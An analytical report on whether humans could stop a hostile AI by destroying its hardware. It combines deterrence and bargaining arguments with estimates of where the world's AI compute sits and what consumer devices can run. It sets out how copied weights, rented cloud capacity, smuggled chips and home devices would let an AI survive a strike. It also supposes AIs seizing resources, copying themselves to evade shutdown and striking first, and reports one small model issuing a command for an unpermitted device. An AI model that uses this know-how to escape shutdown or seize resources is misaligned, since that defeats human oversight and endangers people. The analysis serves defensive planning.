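# How dispersed computing power and copied model weights weaken the option of stopping a hostile AI by destroying its hardware

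## What denial means and what a hostile AI needs in order to run

Denial, in the study of conflict between humans and artificial intelligence, means destroying or withholding what a hostile AI needs in order to run, so that it cannot act or gains less by acting. A hostile AI is any system that pursues goals its owners never wanted and would use force to reach them. However capable such a system becomes, it is still software running on chips that sit in buildings and draw electricity. People can switch off the chips, cut the power or bomb the buildings. Denial capacity is how much of the AI's usable computing power humans could take away.

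Two things weaken humans' ability to stop a hostile AI by destroying its hardware. The chips can spread across so many owners and places that humans can't find them all, and the file that contains the AI can exist in so many copies that destroying any one of them hardly matters. If both go far enough, the AI could keep running even after humans destroyed every large data centre in the world.

### Why the threat might matter to an AI

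Nobody has fought a war against an AI, so the case for denial rests on reasoning about incentives. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask when an AI that could take human resources by force (expropriation) would choose to buy them instead. One reason to buy is that trade keeps producing wealth for both sides, and war would end that trade. War also uses up resources on weapons and destroys more in the fighting, and the AI might lose, in which case it would be destroyed and lose everything it holds. Salib and Goldstein conclude that an AI could ignore these drawbacks only if it expected to win with few losses and negligible risk to itself; denial is a way to raise that risk.

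*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simple game. A superintelligent system that cares nothing for human welfare wants zinc, which humans own. It can pay the market price or steal. If it steals, humans can accept the loss or punish the theft, and the possible punishments include capping the system's electricity and computing power. The system trades if punishment would leave it worse off than paying and humans would lose less by punishing the theft than by accepting it. If humans would lose more by punishing, the system can predict that they won't, so it steals.

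The condition about harm to people is hard for denial to meet, because the data centres that run a hostile AI may also run payrolls and hospitals. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, warn that shutting down an AI embedded in power grids, communications and finance could disrupt civilisation. A threat to wreck the world's data centres might be believable if the AI seized a country, but not if it stole a shipment of zinc. Denial therefore deters large expropriation but probably does little to deter small thefts.

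Thompson stops considering punishment once an AI is far stronger than any government, because it could evade or undo whatever humans tried, and looks instead to other restraints, such as competition between rival AIs. Salib and Goldstein also limit their argument to AIs of "moderate" power, a wide band around human level. In both accounts, an AI escapes punishment because it is strong. Dispersal also makes an AI harder to punish, even if its capabilities haven't improved, once enough of its copies are where no strike can reach them.

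Threatening to destroy an AI's hardware can also backfire. Salib and Goldstein argue that, under present law, an AI company has every reason to switch off or reprogram a system whose goals differ from the company's. They argue that a system that expects this has little more to fear from attacking and something to gain from attacking first. The threat can deter an AI only if the AI believes that trading with humans will keep it running.

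*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) argues that a side whose power is declining has reason to fight before it declines further, as Israel did when it attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Goldstein has growing AI capabilities in mind, but the spread of hardware would also make humans the declining side and give the AI reason to expect an early strike. Goldstein adds that wars are more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win, and expects humans to be overconfident. A government that wrongly believes it can stop an AI by destroying its hardware will turn down bargains it ought to accept, so an honest estimate of denial capacity is worth having even for someone who hopes never to use it.

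### Destroying the machine and destroying the prize

Humans could instead threaten to ruin the resources the AI wants to seize. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the scorched-earth strategy of an army that burns its own crops as it retreats. The threat can affect the AI's calculation in the same way as denial, but it affects humans very differently, and the standard bargaining model of war that Goldstein uses shows why.

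In that model, each side values a war at its chance of winning multiplied by the share of resources that survives the fighting. With even chances and 20% of the resources destroyed, war is worth 40% of the total to each side. Goldstein does not apply the model to hardware, but it can be extended. If humans can disable enough computers to cut the AI's chance of winning to 25%, war is worth 20% to the AI and 60% to humans. If they instead leave the computers alone and threaten to raise the destruction to 60%, war is worth 20% to each side. Both threats give the AI the same reason to avoid war, but humans have far less reason to carry out the second, and the AI would know that.

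The two threats overlap when compute is also what the AI hopes to gain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith writes that a power-seeking AI could use more compute to run many copies of itself, run them faster and train new AI systems. Bombing a data centre therefore destroys both something the AI uses and something it wants. Denial should be measured by how much compute the AI can still run on afterwards.

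"Denial" also has an older meaning in nuclear strategy, which comes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who wrote *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial, which persuades an attacker that the attack will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades the attacker that retaliation will outweigh any gain. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, uses the distinction to analyse NATO's planning. An army dug in along a border deters by denial, and missiles aimed at the attacker's cities deter by punishment. A strike on an AI's hardware is denial in Snyder's sense if it stops a seizure halfway, and punishment if humans carry it out in revenge after the seizure has succeeded. The term "denial of hardware" covers both, because it refers to the target, the AI's means of running.

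### Weights, accelerators, training and inference

Today's AI models consist of weights, very long lists of numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the size of the leading ones at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

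Suitable hardware mostly means accelerators, which are chips built for the calculations AI needs. The most common are the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. Accelerators differ in speed, so analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

Developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training produces or improves a model's weights by adjusting these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or work through a plan. According to Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a single cluster of only a few GPUs can then run it.

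If we assume that running one copy of the model takes ten GPUs, the hardware that trained it could run between 1,000 and 10,000 copies at once. An AI that lost 99.99% of a 100,000-GPU cluster would still have ten GPUs, enough to run one copy. The number of copies also understates how much work the AI can do, because each copy can handle many tasks in parallel.

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to. Preventing a dangerous model from being created requires them to watch the large clusters, but stopping one that already exists requires them to watch every small cluster able to run it, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. The same asymmetry applies to military strikes.

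Some considerations point the other way. The gap between the computing power needed for training and for inference is a feature of current methods, as Barnett says, and could narrow. Models that reason at length already give better results when they run for longer, so an AI with only the minimum number of chips would be slower and perhaps also less capable. It would also need electricity, cooling, network connections if its copies are to work together, and someone or something to replace failed parts. Losing any of these ultimately amounts to losing chips, since an accelerator without power, for example, is unusable until the power returns. Carlsmith expects a power-seeking AI to find automated infrastructure much easier to control than infrastructure that depends on human labour. As long as data centres depend on technicians, humans can slowly deny the AI computing power by not turning up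 for work.

### What a strike could aim for

A strike on a hostile AI's hardware could have any of four goals: ending every running copy, holding the number of copies below a dangerous level, stopping further training, or buying time. Dispersal defeats the first goal most easily, and each later one less easily. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) similarly sort the powers a government might want into restrictions on training, inference and post-training (the further adjustment of a model that already works). They are mainly concerned with orderly regulation, where partial compliance still has some value. In an emergency, the exact goal of a strike matters more.

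When people ask why nobody can just unplug a hostile AI, they usually mean ending every running copy. Barnett and colleagues consider this fairly straightforward, technically, while the AI remains inside data centres, but they are unsure it is feasible at all once the AI has spread widely across personal computers. Druzin and colleagues make the same point about an AI that has distributed copies of itself over the internet, because no central switch could turn them all off. One surviving cluster of ten chips is enough to defeat this goal. A drive in a drawer can also defeat it later, because the weights stored there can be loaded onto new hardware.

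The goal of holding the number of copies below a dangerous level allows some to survive. A handful of copies on scattered machines might be only a serious criminal problem, while tens of thousands working together might be able to contest control of a country. The dangerous number depends on how capable each copy is, and nobody knows what it is. Barnett warns that the world may recognise thresholds of this kind only after crossing them. The goal is still useful because a strike can reduce the number of copies without having to destroy them all.

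Stopping further training is easier, because frontier training takes thousands of accelerators working together, and accelerators that survive in small, scattered groups lack the fast links between them. Stopping it becomes harder if an AI can train over ordinary internet connections. Barnett also points out that a model good enough to do AI research could find better training methods by inference alone, which would reduce the hardware that the next training run needs. An AI with many surviving copies but no large cluster might therefore be only temporarily unable to improve itself.

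Buying time is the most modest goal and the one that dispersal is least able to prevent, since a strike achieves it whenever it destroys more hardware than the AI can quickly replace. Replacement is slow if the AI has to make its own chips. Carlsmith notes that current chip factories cost billions of dollars and that manufacture may take a long time. The value of the time gained depends on how humans use it, for instance whether they can find the remaining copies.

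As a threat, though, delay may be weak. Thompson argues that a digital system has no natural lifespan, because it can be backed up, and so will give great weight to the distant future. Thompson finds this reassuring because a patient AI has reason to keep humans productive, but such an AI would also care little about losing a few years. The threat of delay would deter it only if the delay gave humans a real chance to stop it permanently.

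### Counting what survives

All four goals depend on how much the AI has left to run on. Surviving capacity is the computing power that it could still use after a strike, in H100-equivalents:

surviving capacity = the sum, over all kinds of hardware, of (units × power per unit × share not destroyed × share technically usable × share the AI can obtain)

- *Units* is the number of devices of one kind, such as data-centre GPUs or games consoles.
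- *Power per unit* converts each device into H100-equivalents, so that a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as 0.5.
- *Share not destroyed* is the fraction that still works after the strike and still has electricity.
- *Share technically usable* is the fraction of those survivors with enough memory, suitable software and a good enough connection to do useful work for the AI.
- *Share the AI can obtain* is the fraction of the usable survivors that it could get control of, whether it rents them, takes them or finds owners willing to help.

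Each share applies to what the previous one left over; otherwise the same device could drop out of the count twice.

In an invented example, data centres hold ten million accelerators, each equivalent to one H100. A strike destroys 99% of them. All the survivors are usable and the AI can obtain half, which gives it 50,000 H100-equivalents. There are also a billion small devices, each worth a hundredth of an H100. The strike destroys none of them, but only 1% can run anything useful and the AI can obtain only 1% of those, which adds 1,000 H100-equivalents. With these figures, anyone refining the estimate should study the surviving data centres first. If the AI could obtain every usable small device, they would add 100,000 H100-equivalents and should be studied first instead.

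Discussion of strikes tends to fasten on the percentage destroyed. The remainder is a better guide, as two lines of arithmetic show:

10,000,000 units, 99% destroyed: 100,000 left.
100,000 units, 90% destroyed: 10,000 left.

The strike that destroys a larger percentage of the hardware leaves ten times as much intact. The 100,000 units that survive it also match the upper end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. Barnett makes the same argument about untracked chips. Even if governments can account for a large share of the total, the number they miss may be enough for a large training run.

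The percentage of hardware that must be destroyed to meet each goal depends on how much can be left intact. The table again uses a stock of ten million equal units, with ten units needed to run each copy. It supposes that danger begins above 1,000 copies and that a training run takes 100,000 units. For simplicity, it also assumes that the AI can obtain and use every surviving unit.

| Goal | Largest tolerable remainder | Share the strike must destroy |
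|---|---|---|
| End every running copy | fewer than 10 units | more than 99.9999% |
| Hold copies to 1,000 | 10,000 units | 99.9% |
| Stop further training | fewer than 100,000 units | more than 99% |
| Buy time | whatever the AI cannot quickly build back from | no fixed share |

As the world's stock of hardware grows, every percentage in the table rises, because the tolerable remainders stay the same. Denial therefore becomes harder even if the fraction that a strike can reach never changes.

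When real estimates go into the formula, their errors multiply. If each of the three shares could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of eight. The formula also counts scattered chips the same as connected ones. This matters little for inference, because each copy needs only a small cluster, but it can badly overstate what an AI could train. A remainder of 100,000 H100-equivalents in groups of ten could run 10,000 copies of a model and might still be useless for training its successor.

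## Counting where AI hardware is

The formula for surviving capacity starts with how many units exist and how powerful each one is. The research institute Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales* uses company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage to estimate how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered. It converts these counts to H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit calculations each chip can do per second. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

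Buyers had received about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were running. Epoch's Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held, buyers received roughly another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026. If installation takes three months, about 40 million should be running in early December 2026, though the number could plausibly be 35 or 50 million.

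The inventory below breaks down those 40 million, then lists small devices, which are not included in the total. IT power is the electricity supply for the computing hardware, excluding cooling. Only the smuggling estimate and the site counts and power figures in the first two rows are published. The rest are rough calculations, explained below.

| Where the hardware is | Sites | H100-equivalents | IT power | Countries | Uncertainty |
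|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest sites | 5 | 4.9 million | 4.4 GW | US | Power estimates can be off by a factor of 1.4 |
| Other large sites on public lists | 94, some unfinished | 9 million | 11.3 GW | Mostly US; also Malaysia and China | 7–12 million |
| Other sites of the giant cloud companies | Probably hundreds | 17 million | 17–24 GW | Mostly US, many others | 12–23 million |
| Neoclouds, national projects, company and university servers | Unknown | 5 million together | 5–7 GW | Worldwide | 3–8 million |
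| Military clusters | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Secret |
| Other recorded Chinese hardware | Unknown | 3 million | 4–6 GW | Mostly China | 1.5–4 million |
| Chips smuggled into China by end of 2025 | Unknown | 0.7 million | About 1 GW | China | 0.3–1.6 million |
| *Outside the total:* gaming GPUs and AI-capable PCs | Hundreds of millions of devices | Perhaps 10 million on paper | Household supply | Worldwide | Order of magnitude at best |
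| *Outside the total:* phones and other edge devices | Billions of devices | Perhaps 25 million on paper | Batteries, household supply | Worldwide | Order of magnitude at best |

### The largest sites

In late November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 large AI data centres with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Including cooling and other overheads, they could draw 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Texas has 15 of them, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), which plots the same data, showed 76 sites running and 20 still under construction on 18 November.

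| Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (for comparison) | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |

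Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, had about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity in early November 2026, according to a report by Ben Cottier listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Colossus 2 has grown since then, and the ratio is now about 5.5%. Horinger also needs about two and a half times as much electricity per H100-equivalent, because its Huawei Ascend chips are less efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which traces the site's construction in satellite images, work on the land began in October 2023, the first AI building opened in June 2025, and two more opened in May and August 2026.

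The figures for China are probably too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch's data on AI clusters, treat them as a lower bound because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

The American figures have large errors too. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), analysts often have to infer a site's power from the cooling equipment visible on its roof or grounds, and about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The ranking also changes fast. New Carlisle ranked first on 6 November, when Colossus 2 had 946 MW, but by the end of the month Colossus 2 had added 300 MW and overtaken it.

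*Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch analysis, put these sites' share of the world's compute at 26%, or 5.2 million H100-equivalents, at the end of March 2026. Since then, builders have enlarged many sites and analysts have added others to the list. The five largest sites average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and sites with older chips have perhaps 700. At those rates, the sites' 15.7 GW supports between 11 and 17 million H100-equivalents, around a third of the world total. Destroying all 99 sites would leave roughly 26 million H100-equivalents.

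The site data miss many sites below about 100 MW, so they don't establish the common view, stated by Barnett, that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. If the remaining 26 million H100-equivalents are in data centres averaging 50 MW, there are between 500 and 750 of those. Inspectors could visit that many buildings in a year, but hitting them all at once in a military attack would be much harder.

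### The giant cloud companies' other sites

Ownership of AI hardware is far more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) puts Microsoft at just under 3.5 million, Amazon at about 2.5 million, Meta at 2.25 million and Oracle at just over 1 million. The five companies' total is therefore a little over 14 million, which is consistent with the 71% share.

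If the five still own 71%, they have about 28 million H100-equivalents today. Perhaps 11 million of those are at the sites on Epoch's list, which leaves the 17 million listed in the inventory. That figure is the inventory's largest and one of its least certain, because an error in the world total, the ownership share or the site estimates changes it directly.

Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% would now be about 7 million H100-equivalents spread across all other countries, slightly more than the whole world had at the end of 2024. Even if the US government could switch off every accelerator in the country, it would still need the cooperation of many other governments to shut down the rest.

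### Neoclouds, governments and private servers

Neoclouds are smaller companies that rent out accelerators. Epoch AI thinks they are probably the most important owners of AI hardware after the hyperscalers. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of active data-centre capacity and probably owned more compute than SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are also large, and there are at least dozens more.

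Other owners include national laboratories and companies that buy their own servers to keep their data private. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 were for what it calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States support for national reasons. But companies own most of that hardware, and some of those companies are neoclouds. The inventory therefore combines the rows for national projects and neoclouds to avoid counting the same chips twice.

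Its figure for this group comes from subtraction. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the hyperscalers, SpaceXAI and Chinese owners account for nearly 17 million, including smuggled chips. That leaves a little over 3 million for everyone else. If this group's holdings grew as fast as the total, it has almost 7 million now, and perhaps 2 million of those are at sites on the public list.

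No figure exists for military clusters. Barnett notes that states may have large numbers of chips in sensitive military data centres and be unwilling to let anyone track them. States that expect a ban on advanced AI might also stockpile chips before it begins.

### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved many there anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's.

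The analysts estimated that figure in two ways. They started with indictments and press investigations, which alleged that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted. They lowered this number because some allegations might be false, then raised it to include undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter of diverted compute is detected. The result was 530,000. They also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle, which gave 700,000. Both methods depend on guesses about hidden activity, and the detection rate alone could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

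Other evidence suggests substantial smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

A chip with no sales record can still be easy to find. A smuggled server in a large Chinese data centre is as visible from above, and as dependent on cooling, as a legally imported one. Small buyers are harder to find. Some sellers told reporters that they handled dozens of chips a month, and a few dozen accelerators fit in an ordinary office building. Since a few GPUs can run a frontier model, even the low estimate of 290,000 H100-equivalents is a large amount of untracked hardware.

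### How cloud rental separates models from buildings

Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal where a particular AI is running. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. SpaceX built its data centres for its own models but now rents some of their capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

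Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents compute from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers, and that Meta, which owns more than 2 million H100-equivalents, still rents from Google and CoreWeave. The big clouds also sell access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others through their own services. The same model can therefore run at the same time on several companies' hardware, in several of each cloud's regions.

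The leading developers use too much computing power to fit in a single building or campus. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, more than Colossus 2 contains even now. To remove one developer's model, a strike would have to hit many sites with different owners, and each site might also be running other customers' work.

A hostile AI could also run on hardware its developer doesn't use, if it gained access. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used about 6 million H100-equivalents. About 10 million more were running elsewhere, on tasks such as choosing advertisements and serving smaller AI companies.

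Rental increases the number of sites to destroy much more than the number of owners to contact. If they cooperate, the five hyperscalers can switch off about 71% of the world's AI compute, wherever it is. Bombing the same hardware would mean finding hundreds of buildings in dozens of countries. Concentrated ownership therefore mainly helps with an orderly shutdown, and only if the owners still control their machines when they are asked to switch them off.

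### A rising share and a rising remainder

The largest sites are growing faster than the world total. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024, while the compute sold each quarter takes about nine months to double. This continues an older trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) uses data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and finds that training compute grew mainly because supercomputers became larger. The largest had more than 100,000 chips by 2025.

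The known large sites also appear to hold a growing share of the total. When Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* appeared, 13 American sites had about 15% of the world's compute. The share held by known sites was 26% by March 2026 and is perhaps a third now. Part of that rise is real growth and part comes from analysts adding sites to the list, but the published figures don't show exactly how much is due to each.

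Ownership figures don't have this problem, and they show why a rising share can mislead. The end-of-2024 share in the table is the midpoint of the two published figures, and the late-2026 share assumes no change since 2025.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, H100-equivalents | 6.7 million | 20 million | 40 million |
| Share owned by the five hyperscalers | 67% | 71% | 71% |
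| Owned by everyone else | 2.2 million | 5.8 million | 11.6 million |

The last row matters most for denial. Although the hyperscalers' share rose, the amount of compute outside their control grew fivefold in two years. Even if their share had jumped to 80% in 2026, everyone else would have 8 million H100-equivalents, more than at the end of 2025.

The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. They accounted for slightly over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026, but Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's other customers led the growth. Google and Amazon have kept their share up partly by designing chips for their own use. Google's chips are now a large part of world supply. Google's manufacturing partner, Broadcom, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. Broadcom has also planned to sell some directly to Anthropic,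 and those chips would not count toward the hyperscalers' share.

### Small devices and the memory shortage

Epoch's figure of 40 million covers only dedicated AI chips, so it leaves out phones and PCs, which are far more numerous. Their combined theoretical speed is large. To illustrate with round numbers, a hundred million gaming cards, each a tenth as fast as an H100, would add up to 10 million H100-equivalents, and five billion phones, each a two-hundredth as fast as an H100, would add 25 million. Most of that speed is probably useless to an AI that needs a lot of memory.

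Demand from AI is now slowing the growth of this stock. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that the few companies that make the fast memory in AI chips also make memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and that demand from AI raised prices in all of those industries in 2025. In a forecast reported in December 2026, the market researcher IDC expects the memory shortage to reduce sales of phones and PCs.

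In the short run, the shortage pushes new memory into data centres, where humans can more easily find it. It does not reduce the number of devices people already own, and people who can't afford a new phone will keep their old one longer. Falling shipments mainly slow the growth in the number of devices with plenty of memory.

Computers in orbit and in private homes could eventually spread AI hardware much further. Epoch's site list can't be used to measure this spread, because it defines a data centre as one or more buildings and mostly omits small ones. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 in November 2025. An orbital cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 90 MW at the efficiency of the largest sites on the ground, and solar arrays of that size would be hard to overlook. Reliable figures for homes are lacking, but electricity limits the size of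 each installation, since 1,000 H100-equivalents use as much power as 700 average American homes. A household network would therefore need to be spread over many houses with a few chips each, and even a million houses with one H100 each would add only 2.5% to the world total.

### How the counts go wrong

It is easy to count the same chips more than once, because they can appear under the company that owns them, the developer that rents them and the site that houses them. Adding those three lists together would count them three times. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips both under Oracle's name and in the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Nvidia's sales figures also already include smuggled chips, so a count based on those figures should mark the location of these chips as uncertain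 rather than add them again.

Counts also mix running chips with chips on order. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that more than 60 large sites, operating or under construction, represented 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed compute. Those numbers imply 44 million deployed worldwide, but the sales trend suggests that buyers had received only about 33 million by then. Most likely, the 12 million includes planned capacity. A strike planner who used that figure would overestimate how much of the world's compute the large sites hold.

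Counting retired chips causes a smaller error. Epoch doesn't subtract them, because AI hardware generally lasts for several years and recent sales far exceed older ones. Even if owners had scrapped every chip they bought before 2025, the total would fall by only a sixth. When the aim is to destroy a hostile AI's hardware, subtracting retired chips could be a worse mistake than counting them, because a chip that its owner has sold second-hand or left in a warehouse can still run a model and is no longer in the building where analysts last recorded it.

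The largest errors come from treating all H100-equivalents as equally useful. The unit measures peak calculation speed, but running a large model also depends on how much memory a chip has, how fast the chip can read it and how quickly chips can exchange data. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that includes memory and communication between chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while its 8-bit calculation speed grew only 2.6-fold. Counting H100-equivalents therefore understates how useful the newest data-centre chips would be to a hostile AI.

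Gaming cards are less useful for running large AI models. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, does about a third as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100, so three of them count as one H100. But each has only 24 GB of memory, against the H100's 80 GB. A leading open model's terabyte of weights would fill more than 40 of these cards, and the model's working data would need further memory. In a data centre, fast links let accelerators share that load. If the cards are in different homes, they have to pass their intermediate results over household internet connections, and the model may run too slowly to be much use.

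## Working out what consumer and edge devices can run

A gaming PC or a television box adds to a hostile AI's surviving capacity only if it can run a useful model at a useful speed. Which models a device can run, and how fast, depend mainly on its memory, so short calculations can show roughly what each kind of device can do.

### Memory and speed

Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, which are the individual numbers in its weights. The memory it needs is:

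memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the chip has to read every weight that takes part in the calculation. When the model is working on a single task, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so the speed limit is roughly:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

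Memory bandwidth is the maximum number of bytes a chip can read from memory per second. Real systems fall short of this maximum, often by half or more.

A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB, so its weights alone need at least thirteen 80 GB H100s. Each H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second. If the chips hold successive parts of the model and work in turn, the limit is just over 3 tokens per second. If they all work on every part together, the limit rises to about 44, but they must then exchange results many times per token, which requires the fast links of a data centre.

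Some closed models are probably much larger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. A model of that size would need 63 H100s at 8 bits per parameter, so the earlier examples, which assumed ten accelerators per copy, underestimate the hardware such an AI would need.

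Many large models use only part of their weights for each token. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time. At 8 bits per parameter, the chips read 32 GB per token instead of 1,000 GB, and the limit for thirteen H100s taking turns rises from 3 tokens per second to about 105. The memory requirement stays the same, because the next token may need different weights.

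This design makes slower hardware with a lot of memory more useful. Apple has sold a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory for close to $10,000. Two of them can hold a model like Kimi K2 at 4 bits per weight and generate at most about 50 tokens per second. Few people own these machines, but they look like ordinary office computers.

A model with 27 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 13.5 GB of memory, which fits on one gaming card. The RTX 4090 can read about 1 TB of memory per second, and generating each token requires reading all the weights once, so the model could produce up to about 75 tokens per second, much faster than people read.

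At the bottom of the range, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) tested a one-billion-parameter model on a small computer with 4 GB of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens per second. Its weights took up 768 MB, so the computer was reading roughly 10 GB per second from memory. The model passed six of eight checks, but when asked to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it produced the command anyway. The four-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 GB of memory, and the computer had only 3 GB free.

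| Hardware | Total memory | Model | Size of weights | Tokens per second, one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small home computer | 4 GB | 1 billion parameters, 4 bits | 0.8 GB | 13 (measured) |
| Recent high-end phone | 12 GB | 8 billion, 4 bits | 4 GB | Up to 17 |
| One RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 27 billion, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | Up to 75 |
| Two 512 GB desktops | 1,024 GB | 1 trillion, 32 billion in use, 4 bits | 500 GB | Up to 50 |
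| Thirteen H100s taking turns | 1,040 GB | 1 trillion, 32 billion in use, 8 bits | 1,000 GB | Up to 105 |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that phones and laptops increasingly contain processors designed for efficient inference. These processors save battery power and speed up the arithmetic, but they do little to speed up text generation when the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

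Model files are usually larger than the formula predicts. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) lists 0.29 GB for a 4-bit model with 270 million parameters and 3.3 GB for one with four billion, while the formula gives 0.14 GB and 2 GB. Most "4-bit" files keep some weights at higher precision, which adds proportionally more to small models. A 27-billion-parameter model is usually 16 or 17 GB and still fits on the gaming card.

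Long tasks need extra memory because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written. If a model has 60 layers (successive stages of the calculation) and each stores 2,048 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, it needs about 0.25 MB per token. After loading 13.5 GB of weights, a 24 GB card has room for about 43,000 tokens. That is more than enough to answer a question, but an agent that works on software for hours may process several hundred thousand. Newer designs store less per token, and an agent can summarise its earlier work to save space, at the risk of losing a detail it needs later.

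The speed limits also understate the advantage of data centres. An accelerator with spare memory can read a weight once and use it for a hundred tasks at once, which multiplies its total output. A gaming card can do this for a few tasks, and a phone has hardly any spare memory for it.

### What quantization costs

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per weight. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a smaller set of values, 256 at 8 bits or 16 at 4 bits. The software typically divides the weights into small blocks and picks a separate scale for each.

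Suppose the weights in one block run from −0.075 to 0.075. At 4 bits, the 16 available values are 0.01 apart, so the software rounds a weight of 0.0372 to 0.035. At 8 bits, the values are about 0.0006 apart, so the rounding error is far smaller. The model adds up thousands of such numbers at each stage, and many of the errors cancel out.

At 8 bits per weight, the loss in quality is usually too small to notice. At 4 bits it is usually modest, and a large model at 4 bits tends to be better than a model half its size at 8 bits, which uses the same memory. Below about 3 bits, quality tends to fall quickly, and small models generally suffer more than large ones.

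A modest loss of accuracy can still matter for long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it completes a 200-step task 37% of the time. If rounding lowers its success rate to 99% per step, it completes the task only 13% of the time. Short tests would barely show this difference. The actual effect is smaller because real agents can catch some of their mistakes.

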